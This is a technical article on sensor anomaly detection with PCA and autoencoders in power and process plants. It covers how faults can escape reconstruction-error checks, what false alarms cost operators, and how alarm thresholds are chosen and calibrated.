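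Xiao and Weng prove that falsified measurements can pass this check as often as real ones. If a model has learned the surface exactly and the false values follow it, the check accepts them with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the threshold allows. This holds however large the falsification is. Exact learning is hard to achieve, because noisy measurements lie slightly off the surface and no compressing model reproduces them perfectly, so the result may not fully hold in practice.

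The experiments used six standard simulated grids with 14 to 200 nodes, real demand curves from Pittsburgh and 2% measurement noise. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the chi-squared test accepted 95.1% of the falsified measurements when the falsifications were the standard size, and a learned detector that uses reconstruction error accepted 96.9%. Tripling the size of the falsifications lowered these figures to 92.4% and 94.6%. Even then, the chi-squared test flagged only 7.6% of the falsified samples, compared with the 5% of normal samples it was set to flag.

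A fault can imitate the normal relations between measurements only if it changes them in a coordinated way. When Xiao and Weng allowed changes to only some of the measurements, the test caught more of the altered data, and its acceptance rate dropped sharply once the number of changeable measurements fell below a critical level. A single failing sensor in a plant with many related sensors will usually break some relation. The test is more likely to miss faults with a common cause, or a real change in the plant that all sensors report correctly.

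Blakely includes such cases in the test set for plant detectors, which applies nine kinds of artificial disturbance to recordings of normal operation. One moves coupled channels together so that the physical relations still hold, and another moves several thermocouples together so that the spatial pattern of temperatures stays plausible. A third replaces live readings with an earlier stretch. If every sensor replays the same stretch, the detector calculates the same errors as it did the first time. At the second of four severity levels, the values are often far from normal operation but never leave the range allowed for each channel, so a simple limit alarm doesn't go off either.

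### Autoencoders that rebuild the anomaly

The flat surface of a PCA model extends without limit, so a point on it can be any distance from the training data and still have zero error, as Bouman and Heskes prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Every point on the surface has the form $a = Pc$, and the model returns it unchanged because $PP^{\top}Pc = Pc$. Making $c$ longer therefore moves $a$ as far away as one likes without adding any error. The invented reactor's model would perfectly reconstruct three readings of 100 standard deviations each. A limit on any single sensor would catch that, so the moderate cases matter more in a plant with ordinary limit alarms.

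The proof also covers linear autoencoders, since they are equivalent to PCA. Many modern networks are nonlinear and use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that such a network can become linear at the edge of its data. Moving further out no longer switches any unit on or off, so the network extends its surface in a straight line.

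They tested this on artificial points in two dimensions, with a bottleneck of one number. One data set was a single cluster of 100 points, another had two clusters, and a third followed a parabola with added noise. With ReLU units, each network rebuilt some region without training data almost perfectly:

- For the single cluster, this region lay well outside the training points, and its error was lower than in much of the area that the normal points occupied.
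- For the two clusters, the region lay in the gap between them, where the network had interpolated.
- For the parabola, the region stretched outwards from the ends of the curve. A larger network that followed the curve better still had it.

Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not extrapolate in this way from the single cluster. With two clusters, they produced a band between the clusters where the error was lower than for many normal points. For a plant with several operating modes, the region between clusters is the important case. If the training data contain full power and shutdown, a mixture of the two may have a small error even though the plant should never be in that condition.

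The third test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The researchers trained an autoencoder only on images of 4, 5 and 7, compressing each to two numbers. They then decoded points from across this two-dimensional space and looked for images with very low error. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, whereas the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47. For a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for normal images. Another low-error region with few training images contained a slanting 1, which is a valid digit. Engineers want some generalisation of this kind.

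These images show that bad regions exist, but they are little evidence of how often a real fault would land in one, because the researchers searched for them. The regions did not always appear. Their presence depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some regions vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. Normal data alone do not show whether a network has such regions, so two networks with the same error on calibration data can miss different faults.

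A given compression method preserves some types of fault better than others. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data* also includes a test on real readings from four temperature sensors in a laboratory. PCA was again more sensitive than the autoencoder to a small shift in one sensor, which clearly changed the distances between the sensors' compressed readings. Setting 5% of that sensor's readings to zero strongly changed the autoencoder's distances, but PCA's changed strongly only at 20%. The experiment used these distances as its score, not the reconstruction error, so it shows only which faults affect the compressed readings.

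### How wide should the bottleneck be?

Designers control this mainly through the width of the bottleneck. In the 20-sensor plant, the correct number of components is five. If the engineers keep 15 instead, the model reproduces the noise in 15 directions and more of the fault, so detection gets worse even though the average error of normal data improves from 15 to 5. Only 2.25 of the noncentrality remains, and the share of faulty samples above the 0.1% threshold drops from 3% to 1%. With 20 components, the model copies every input and the error is always zero.

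If the bottleneck is too narrow, some normal variation remains in the error. Suppose the engineers keep only four components, and the normal variance along the missing one is ten times that of the noise. They must then raise the threshold from 37.7 to about 124 to hold the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, and a fault that adds about seven to the sum will hardly ever push the error over that threshold. *SCAN* (2026) describes the same trade-off for time series. A model that generalises too much also reconstructs simple anomalies and so misses them, while one that generalises too little reconstructs complex normal patterns poorly and raises false alarms.

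When normal operation consists of separate groups, a linear model may have no suitable number of components. For example, a cooling system might send water through pipe A or pipe B, but never both, with sensors for the flow in A, the flow in B and the total. PCA needs two components to reconstruct both kinds of normal operation, but those two components can also reconstruct any readings in which A and B add up to the total. If a leaking valve lets water into both pipes at once, the readings still add up, so the error is zero. With one component, the error is large even during normal operation.

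Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, prove the general version. Any linear model that rebuilds all normal groups must also rebuild all sums of their members. A model without enough capacity tends to keep what the groups have in common and drop what is specific to each, because a direction that only one of ten equally common groups uses contributes only a tenth of its variance to the pooled data. Yamaç and colleagues tested three models on artificial data with two normal groups. These groups had no direction in common, so the narrowest model could only show the loss of accuracy on normal data, and not the preference for shared directions:

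| Model | Average error, normal | Average error, anomalies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two numbers in the bottleneck | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| Linear, one number | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |
| ReLU network, two numbers | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |

The nonlinear network could learn the two groups separately, and it separated the anomalies perfectly. Training on normal data alone does not force it to do so, however. The remedy that Yamaç and colleagues propose adds a penalty for rebuilding too much. During training they disturb a normal sample $s$ to get $\tilde{s}$, feed $\tilde{s}$ to the network, and score its output $\hat{s}$ with

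$$L = d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\{0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\}$$

where $d$ is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean original. The second is positive when the output lies too close to the disturbed input, and the required gap grows with the disturbance and the factor $\alpha$. Ordinary reconstruction of undisturbed samples stays in the objective as well. In a further step, the researchers freeze the trained network and train a second autoencoder in the same way on its compressed numbers, to remove abnormal patterns that passed through the first.

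On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the original network from Bouman and Heskes had an AUC of 0.866. Widening the bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised it to 0.893, then adding the new training objective raised it to 0.897, and adding the second autoencoder raised it to 0.909. Hiding parts of the input and encouraging sparse compressed values brought it to 0.929. Widening helped more than the new objective alone, which suggests that two numbers were too few for three digits. For a harder choice of seven normal digits, the objective and the second autoencoder together raised the AUC from 0.704 to 0.816, but for another choice they added only about 0.01.

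An average over all anomalies hides large differences in how well each kind is detected. In a separate analysis of the same three normal digits, Yamaç and colleagues used held-out normal images to set thresholds on two scores for a combined false-alarm rate of 5%. The first score, the image's reconstruction error, flagged 88% of the eights but only 12% of the ones and 10% of the nines. The second score, the error of the second autoencoder on the compressed numbers, flagged 58% of the ones. Even together, the two scores missed 87% of the nines.

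They also trained networks on sharp photographs and tested them on degraded ones. The ordinary autoencoder detected added noise with an AUC of 1.000, but a variational autoencoder, which forces its compressed numbers towards a simple probability distribution, reached only 0.133 for blur, far worse than guessing. Its squared error was roughly a ninth as large on the most strongly blurred images as on the sharp ones, because a blurred image contains less detail to get wrong. Stuck or sluggish sensors also produce smoother signals than healthy ones, so a detector in a plant could rank their signals as more normal than those of healthy sensors.

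The new objective raised the AUC for blurred images from 0.568 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.889. Rainy and underwater images are a better test, because the training disturbances included blur and noise but nothing like rain or underwater conditions. The AUC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rainy images and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater ones. All these tests involved images, heart recordings or medical records. The theoretical guarantee covers only disturbances close to those used in training, so a plant would need to train with disturbances that resemble its own faults.

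Bottleneck width may matter less in other designs. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) varied the width from 5 to 300 on three data sets. The AUC levelled off well before 200 and did not fall afterwards. The error on normal data kept shrinking while the error on outliers stayed high, which the paper attributes to how its bottleneck clips values. That design still depends on clean training data. Its average AUC on seven small data sets was 0.833 with only normal training samples and 0.751 when 5% of the training samples were anomalies, because the model then learned to reconstruct some of the anomalies.

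### Leakage between sensors

The part of a fault that passes into the reconstruction also distorts the estimates for healthy sensors, as happened in the three-sensor reactor. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) extracts the residual with the matrix $I - PP^{\top}$, whose entries determine the size of this effect. A fault of size $\delta$ in sensor $j$ changes that sensor's own residual by $(1 - h)\,\delta$ and the residual of every other sensor $i$ by $-(PP^{\top})_{ij}\,\delta$. In the 20-sensor plant, a $3\sigma$ shift changes the faulty sensor's residual by $2.25\sigma$ and each of the other 19 typically by about $0.3\sigma$. The effect is far larger on a sensor closely related to the faulty one, and in the three-sensor reactor it was half the size of the faulty sensor's own residual.

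Leakage can therefore lead a technician to check the wrong instrument. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) notes that leakage, also known as smearing, impairs any method that identifies faulty sensors from residuals. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty to the training of a recurrent neural network (the family that includes LSTM) to keep the influences of different sensors apart. The method identified the right sensor in 83% of the single-fault tests.

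Dahiya and Gupta compared several ways of finding the faulty sensor on their diesel engine. They injected five types of fault into the readings and formed 31,500 groups of 20 operating points each, all at engine speeds absent from the models' training data. One method replaces a suspected reading with an estimate from the speed, the torque and one other sensor, then checks whether this improves the engine model's prediction of a different sensor. All the methods received the same alarms.

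| How the method picks the sensor | Right sensor, among groups with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Largest prediction error, adjusted for the model's uncertainty | 97.4% |
| Testing replacements | 96.7% |
| PCA reconstruction | 91.8% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 85.7% |
| Prediction errors adjusted for their correlation | 82.3% |

Testing replacements is meant to cope with leakage, but picking the sensor with the largest adjusted error worked equally well here. This may be partly because the engine model, unlike PCA and an autoencoder, never uses a sensor's own reading to predict it. The autoencoder's figure understates what such a network can do, because its training had not converged in 19 of 21 runs. A better fit to normal data did not guarantee better identification. In a preliminary comparison, an ensemble of regression trees predicted healthy readings slightly more accurately than a simple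 polynomial model, but it picked the right sensor in 78% of cases, compared with 93% for the polynomial.

### Telling a noise limit from a model failure

When a test fault raises no alarm, engineers need to find out whether noise or the model is responsible. Better instruments or more readings can reduce the effect of noise, but they won't reveal a fault that leaves no residual.

Injecting the same fault into normal recordings at increasing sizes can show whether noise or the model is hiding it. If noise is hiding the fault, detection improves steadily as the fault grows. In the 20-sensor plant, the squared error flags 3% of the samples at a shift of $3\sigma$, half at $5.6\sigma$ and about 97% at $8\sigma$. If the error stays flat while the fault grows, the model is reconstructing the fault. Engineers should repeat this test for each type of fault they care about, because the results can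 differ widely. Dahiya and Gupta's detector raised an alarm for nearly all groups with a shifted or noisy sensor, 80% of those with intermittent zeros, 57% of those with a wrong scale and 26% of those with readings capped at an upper limit. Some of the caps changed no readings, so those groups had no fault to detect. The detector also raised an alarm for 6.8% of the healthy groups.

Another check is to average each sensor's residual over a steady stretch of the fault before squaring it. Averaging 100 samples with independent noise reduces the noise tenfold, to less than $0.1\sigma$, so the $2.25\sigma$ in the faulty sensor's residual stands out. Autocorrelated noise requires more samples. The model may also have a constant error in that operating mode, which engineers can estimate by averaging a normal stretch from the same mode and then subtract. If the averaged residual is still clearly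 different from zero, the fault was present in the residual but was hidden by noise or diluted by the sum over sensors. A test aimed at the suspected sensor, run on the same single samples, then shows how much of the lost sensitivity came from the sum.

If the averaged residual is close to zero, it helps to try a model with a narrower bottleneck, or one that predicts each sensor only from the others. If either model has a large error on the faulty data and a small one on normal data, the original network was copying the fault. If both models also have small errors on the faulty data, the readings are probably consistent with one another, and the engineers need information from outside the model's inputs, such as a controller's output, a reading from an independent instrument or a record of the operators' commands.

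These checks require a fault to test with. For a network about to go into service, Bouman and Heskes recommend looking for inputs that it rebuilds well but should not. If the bottleneck has only two numbers, engineers can decode a grid of points and inspect those with low error. For larger bottlenecks, they suggest using an optimisation algorithm to search for such points.

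## How many false alarms does a threshold produce, and what do they cost?

A false-alarm rate is a share of a detector's decisions, so the number of false alarms also depends on how many decisions it makes. Blakely evaluates detectors on a 30-second grid, which gives 2,880 decisions a day. At that frequency, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three normal samples flagged a day, and a rate of 1% means about 29. The detector at PUR-1 makes a decision every second, or 86,400 a day, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 86 false flags a day.

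In the invented reactor with three sensors, the reconstruction error exceeds the threshold at one normal moment in 1,800. If the detector checks every second, it raises a false alarm every half hour on average. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the small fault would produce one every 76 seconds.

### From a rate to alarms per day

If the detector decides every $\Delta$ seconds, has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, and its errors are independent from one decision to the next, the average time between false alarms is

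$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\alpha}$$

| Time between decisions | Decisions a day | False flags a day at 0.1% | Average time between them | Rate that gives one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 | 17 minutes | 0.00004% |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 2.9 | 8.3 hours | 0.0012% |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 0.14 | 7 days | 0.023% |

The last row matters for comparing detectors because they produce scores at different rates. In Blakely's tests, a detector that scores each sample produced about 20 scores for every one from a neural forecaster that works on windows. If both have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per score, the per-sample detector interrupts operators with about 20 times as many false alarms. Blakely therefore treats the rate as an upper limit on a statistical error and lets each site decide how many alarms it can tolerate.

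If false alarms are independent and average about three a day, about one day in 18 will have none and about one in 14 will have six or more.

False alarms in a real plant are seldom independent. A slow disturbance in the cooling water can keep the reconstruction error high for several minutes, and overlapping windows share most of their data. The PUR-1 window covers 20 seconds, so a single bad reading stays in it for 20 successive decisions and could produce 20 flags that operators would regard as one alarm.

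Let $p$ be the probability that the detector flags the next normal sample when it has just flagged one. A run of flags then lasts $1/(1-p)$ samples on average, and the average time between the starts of two runs is

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the score is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive samples. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probability $p$ that a flagged sample is followed by another is about 0.44. The three flags a day then form about 1.6 runs, and runs start 15 hours apart on average, instead of the 8.3 hours expected if samples were independent. With $p = 0.95$, a run lasts 20 samples on average and a new one starts about once a week.

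The false-alarm rate is 0.1% in all these cases, which adds up to about 8.8 hours of flagged time over a year. That time could be spread over a thousand isolated half-minutes or fall within a single day, and a study that reports only the rate per sample doesn't show which. A study that counts episodes also has to define when an episode ends, because a score that hovers around the threshold can produce dozens of short ones.

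Most plants need more than one detector. A plant with 100 independent monitors, each deciding every 30 seconds with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, has 288 false flags a day, or 12 an hour. Reducing the total to one a day, or one per monitor every 100 days, requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.00035%. With Gaussian noise and an alarm in one direction only, this raises the threshold from 3.1 to 4.5 standard deviations. The share of samples flagged during a fault of four standard deviations then falls from 82% to 31%.

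When monitors share a sensor, a fault in that sensor can set off several of them at once. Operators are then interrupted less often than if the monitors erred independently, but each interruption brings more alarms.

### One real event in a year

A detector that checks one sample every 30 seconds makes 1,051,200 decisions a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,050 normal samples. If the plant has one fault that year, lasting an hour, and the detector flags 75% of the 120 samples taken during it, 90 flags are correct. Only about 8% of all flags then come from the fault, although the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of normal samples.

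Bayes' theorem gives the same figure. If $\pi_1$ is the share of samples taken during a fault, $\pi_0 = 1 - \pi_1$ the share taken in normal operation, and $d$ the detection rate, the probability that a flagged sample comes from a fault is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi_1 d}{\pi_1 d + \pi_0\,\alpha}$$

Here $\pi_1$ is about 0.0001, so $\alpha$ must be of the same order for a flag to be as likely true as false.

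| False-alarm rate | False flags a year | Share of flags that come from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,500 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,050 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 105 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 11 | 90% |

The table is optimistic, because it keeps the detection rate at 75% in every row. A stricter threshold would lower it.

Counting episodes instead of individual flags makes the imbalance worse, because the 90 correct flags all belong to one event. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, the false flags form about 590 runs. Staff who spent half an hour on each run would work nearly 300 hours in a year and find one fault.

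### What frequent alarms do to operators

The International Society of Automation's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that each alarm should be useful to the operator and that the plant should decide in advance how to respond to it. A high reconstruction error fits these criteria badly because it shows that the readings are unusual together, but doesn't indicate a particular action until somebody has looked into the cause.

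Process plants limit alarms using the ISA-18.2 standard, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA's guide 191, *Alarm Systems* (4th edition, 2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets. In steady operation, each operator console should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, act and see the process recover. Two alarms in ten minutes is already below standard, and more than two is poor. More than ten is an alarm flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

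The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the upper limit in the three documents as 12 alarms an hour over the long term. The 100 monitors in the earlier example would reach that limit with false alarms alone, and if one operator received them all, there would be no capacity left for real ones. According to the magazine, these figures are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees and are a starting point for a plant that is just beginning to manage its alarms.

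The IChemE Safety Centre warns that when the alarm rate is poor even in stable operation, operators no longer believe every alarm and get into the habit of ignoring them. Its guidance cites no experiment for this, but the habit is easy to understand when faults are rare, because someone who has checked several hundred alarms without finding a fault has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

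An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people in July 1994. In the ten minutes before it, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. The investigation found that alarms arriving this fast led operators to cancel them as a nuisance without necessarily recognising what they were. These were mostly not false alarms in the sense used here, because the plant really was in trouble, so the accident is evidence about the effect of too many, poorly ranked alarms. Still, a monitor that adds false alarms during such an upset takes up attention that operators need for the real ones.

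A few signals often cause most of the alarms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms made up 85% of all alarm activity and one of them went off 921 times in seven days, or about once every 11 minutes. Alarms averaged one a minute. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26%, to about seven alarms every ten minutes, still well above the target of one. The briefing also warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the cause some other way.

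Chattering alarms switch on and off repeatedly within a short time. The IChemE Safety Centre attributes them to hardware faults and to missing settings such as a delay or a deadband. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the value has moved some distance back past the limit. A reconstruction error that fluctuates around its threshold would also cause chattering, and a deadband would merge the repeated alarms into one without changing the threshold.

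Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the plant uses the detector for. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright, a supplier of monitoring software, said at a May 2026 meeting that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of its alarms. These are correct detections for an instrument technician but false alarms for an operator who needs to know whether a pump is failing.

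### Switching the detector off when power changes

One way to avoid false alarms is to turn the detector off when they are most likely. Nuclear plants have mostly run at or near full power, so their archives contain few readings from lower levels, and a model trained on them can have large errors when the power drops in a healthy plant. *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2023) describes the current approach as turning the algorithms off when the power falls below a set level. This prevents false alarms during that period, but the detector also misses any fault that appears then.

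A detection rate measured at full power leaves out the faults that begin while the detector is off. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faults while it is on, and the plant spends 5% of the year below the cut-off. If faults are equally likely at any time, the detector catches 76% over the whole year. If a quarter of all faults begin while the detector is off, it catches 60%. Farber and colleagues expect the problem to grow if plants run at reduced power for longer periods.

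Some faults do begin during a power change. Slides from the NRC's *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) include a case presented by the monitoring company Metroscope. A plant opens certain drain valves on its steam turbine during start-up and should close them afterwards. After one start-up, diagnostics for steady operation found an unexplained loss of 6 megawatts but could not pinpoint the valve. A second model, which followed the valve positions during start-ups, identified three valves that had stayed open, and the operators recovered the lost power. The account comes from a company that sells such models, but it shows that a detector for steady operation can lack the information needed to locate a fault.

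Farber and colleagues tested whether detectors could keep working through power changes, using simulated masses connected by springs and dampers. Plentiful data with one mass held still represented full power, and a few samples with all masses moving represented reduced power. When the relations between the masses were linear, several methods performed well with very little reduced-power data, including one that gives those samples more weight in training. When the relations were nonlinear, the nonlinear methods needed far more reduced-power data. Linear methods applied to the same data had some success, probably because some linear patterns carried over.

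Yun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, later transferred some features learned at full power to reduced-power operation and outperformed two other transfer methods. Their data were synthetic too. Springs and masses are much simpler than a plant whose pumps, valves and controllers all change together, so these results do not yet show that a plant could safely leave its detector on.

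### A detector that warns too often

At the other extreme, engineers can keep the detector on and accept many false alarms. Silva, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming*, ran 17 four-millimetre drills through iron plates until each failed, after 18 to 107 holes. They recorded each hole with an ultrasonic microphone and reduced the sound to 46 numbers. They labelled the first half of each drill's life as normal and the last fifth as the stage before jamming, and left the rest unlabelled.

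A study of 17 drills trained an autoencoder for each drill on the first five holes made by the other 16, and set the threshold so that 99.5% of the training errors fell below it. The autoencoders warned of all 17 failures, but they also raised an early warning on eight drills during the stable first half of their lives. These counts are per drill, and the same 17 drills supplied both the failures and the normal periods, so there was no separate group of drills that stayed sound.

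Eight warnings is far more than the threshold would suggest. Half a drill's life is fewer than 31 holes for all but one of the drills. If one hole above the threshold is enough for a warning, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per hole would produce only one or two warnings among the 17 stable periods. The extra warnings probably occur because an unfamiliar drill sounds different from the drills used in training, even when it is healthy. Catching 17 out of 17 also doesn't prove that the detector never misses, because with so few drills, a true miss rate as high as 16% would still produce a perfect score one time in 20.

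Silva and colleagues accept more false warnings in exchange for fewer missed failures because a warning prompts a preventive check, which carries no risk, whereas a jam can damage the workpiece, the drill and the machine. They compared the autoencoder with a supervised classifier trained on examples of both stable and worn drills. The classifier raised only four false warnings but missed nine of the 17 failures. The autoencoder raised four more false warnings and missed nine fewer failures, so it is the better choice unless a needless check costs more than 2.25 times as much as a jam.

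The drill results also benefit from a high base rate of faults. Every drill jammed within 107 holes, so 17 of the 25 warnings were correct. In a power plant with one fault a year, a detector that gave a false alarm in about half of all normal periods would be useless.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Decision theory turns this reasoning into a rule for where to put the threshold. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Given a reading $x$, staying silent has an expected cost of $P(\text{fault} \mid x)\,C_M$, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of $P(\text{normal} \mid x)\,C_{FA}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when the first exceeds the second. Bayes' theorem replaces the two probabilities with the likelihood ratio $\Lambda(x)$ and the probabilities of fault and normal operation before the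 reading, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{fault})}{p(x \mid \text{normal})} > \frac{C_{FA}\,\pi_0}{C_M\,\pi_1}$$

This rule sets the cut-off on $\Lambda$, which the Neyman-Pearson lemma leaves open. The cut-off is higher when faults are rarer or false alarms have worse consequences, and lower when misses have worse consequences.

The radiation monitor with a normal average of 100 counts and a leak average of 120 can serve as an example. Suppose it takes one count a day, and that the chance of a leak on any given day is one in 10,000, or about one leak in 27 years. All the costs here are invented. A false alarm that sends a technician to look costs 500 dollars, and a missed leak costs one million. The right-hand side is then

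$$\frac{500 \times 0.9999}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001} \approx 5$$

For this monitor, $\Lambda(k) = e^{-20}\cdot 1.2^k$, which exceeds 5 when the count is above 118. At that threshold, the monitor flags 55% of leak days and 3.5% of normal days. This produces about 13 false alarms a year, which cost about 6,400 dollars in total.

The probability of a fault is usually the least reliable input to the rule. If leaks are ten times rarer than the engineers assume, the correct threshold is about 13 counts higher. Engineers can also underestimate the cost of a false alarm. If each one makes the staff a little less likely to respond to a real alarm, its full cost might be 5,000 dollars instead of 500. The threshold then rises to 131 counts, and the monitor flags 15% of leak days instead of 55%.

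The rule also needs $p(x \mid \text{fault})$, which cannot be estimated from normal data alone. Engineers can inject faults, estimate the distribution of the error during them, and apply the rule to those faults. Often they set a limit on false alarms instead. That limit implies an unstated judgement about how serious a missed fault is relative to a false alarm, and a limit that is sensible for a cooling fan can be reckless for a coolant pump.

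### Advisory monitors and automatic shutdowns

The rule gives very different thresholds for the same instrument, depending on what an alarm triggers. Suppose the radiation monitor shut the plant down automatically. A day's lost production at a 1,000-megawatt plant costs about a million dollars at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour.

| What an alarm does | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed | Alarm above | False alarms a year |
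|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a technician to look | $500 | $1 million | 5 | 118 counts | 13 |
| Shuts the plant down | $1 million | $1 million | 10,000 | 160 counts | practically none |
| Shuts the plant down, where a missed leak could become a major accident | $1 million | $1 billion | 10 | 122 counts | 5 |

With the second row's threshold of 160 counts, the monitor almost never reacts to a leak that averages 120 counts, but it reacts more than 99% of the time to a leak that doubles the normal count. A plant can therefore use both thresholds, a low one to alert an engineer early and a high one to trigger an automatic response.

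The third row shows that an automatic shutdown does not always call for a high threshold. If a miss is catastrophic, the threshold drops almost to the advisory level, and the plant would have five needless shutdowns a year. No operator would accept that, so the plant would need a better measurement before automating the shutdown.

A technical report published by the NRC gives a simulated example of two alarm levels. In a reactor coolant pump, a heat exchanger protects the bearings from the hot reactor water. If it leaks, reactor water escapes into a separate cooling system, where a flow sensor raises an alarm. The plant then closes the return line to stop the leak. In the simulator, this alarm goes off only at leaks above 50 gallons a minute. The condition monitoring in the report is meant to detect leaks below five gallons a minute, while there is still time to plan a repair. Its false alarms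 would take up an engineer's time, while a false alarm from the flow sensor would interrupt the pump's cooling.

NRC staff have also tried an autoencoder as an advisory monitor, meant to alert staff to unusual performance. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) trained one on seven signals related to a boiling water reactor's recirculation pumps, taken from four hours of simulated full-power operation. It recognised the onset of the pump faults the researchers had planned for. It did worse on a leaking heat exchanger tube, a fault they added later, because the seven signals carried too little information about it. Such a miss is acceptable in an advisory monitor only if the plant's ordinary alarms and tests would still find the leak.

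### How the US regulator grades monitoring by risk

The NRC has been working out how closely to examine such systems. Iyengar, who leads the NRC's reactor engineering research branch, presented a graded approach in May 2026 that matches the scrutiny to the safety significance of the monitoring. It considers four factors:

- the importance of the equipment to safety, in the four classes of the federal rule 10 CFR 50.69, which separate equipment by its formal safety status and by its actual contribution to safety;
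- the function of the monitoring, which may describe a condition, diagnose a fault or predict a failure;
- the significance of a failure of the monitoring, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction;
- the maturity of the technology, from proven to novel.

An autoencoder that suggests when to inspect a ventilation fan would rank low on the first and third factors, but would count as novel on the fourth. The same network would deserve much more scrutiny if a plant used it to replace a periodic test of safety equipment. The NRC is already looking at condition monitoring as an alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which stop water from flowing backwards. Without the test, a fault that the monitor misses could remain until the valve is needed, so a miss should count for more in the decision rule and the threshold should be lower.

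The four factors determine how much scrutiny a system gets but do not set a false-alarm rate, so a plant still has to justify its own rate from its decision interval, its number of monitors and the work each alarm causes. At the NRC meeting, a participant raised a related subject by asking the agency to consider ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. Participants also discussed how far the agency's oversight extends to monitoring of equipment that is not safety-related.

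## How is the alarm threshold set, and does it keep its promised false-alarm rate?

After choosing a false-alarm rate, a plant's engineers have to find the reconstruction-error threshold that produces it. They usually have only normal data, and at a rate of 0.1% the threshold depends on the largest thousandth of the errors in those data. The invented plant with 20 sensors is a good test for the usual methods because theory gives its correct threshold. For a rate of 0.1%, this is 37.7, the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 15 degrees of freedom.

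### Mean plus a few standard deviations

The simplest rule takes the average error in normal operation, $\mu_E$, and adds a multiple of the standard deviation, $\sigma_E$:

$$T = \mu_E + k\,\sigma_E$$

Engineers often choose $k = 3$ because a normally distributed quantity lies more than three standard deviations above its mean only 0.135% of the time. A squared reconstruction error can't fall below zero and has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so it exceeds this threshold more often. In the 20-sensor plant, the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5.5, which puts the threshold at 31.4. About 0.8% of samples from normal operation exceed it, nearly six times the expected share. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% requires $k = 4.1$.

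The gap widens when the residual has fewer independent directions. The reactor with three sensors has only two, so $k = 3$ gives a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. If the distribution of the error is unknown, the only guaranteed limit on the rate comes from Cantelli's inequality, which is $1/(1+k^2)$, or 10% for $k = 3$.

The confidence level reported for an alarm limit can also be misleading. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) assumes that Hotelling's T² is normally distributed and uses the mean plus three standard deviations as its 99% alarm limit. Under that assumption, this would be a 99.87% limit, with about a seventh of the false alarms expected from a 99% limit.

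In the version that *FourStat* (2026) describes, the mean and standard deviation come from the training data, whose smaller errors lower the threshold further.

### A percentile of the calibration errors

A percentile threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Engineers sort the errors on calibration data and set the threshold so that the desired share lies above it. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) fits the model on one part of the normal data and takes the limits from the other. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each signal at the largest error in unseen normal data. With $n$ independent calibration windows, the next normal window exceeds such a maximum with probability $1/(n+1)$. A monitor with 20 signals could raise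 false alarms up to 20 times as often as a monitor with one.

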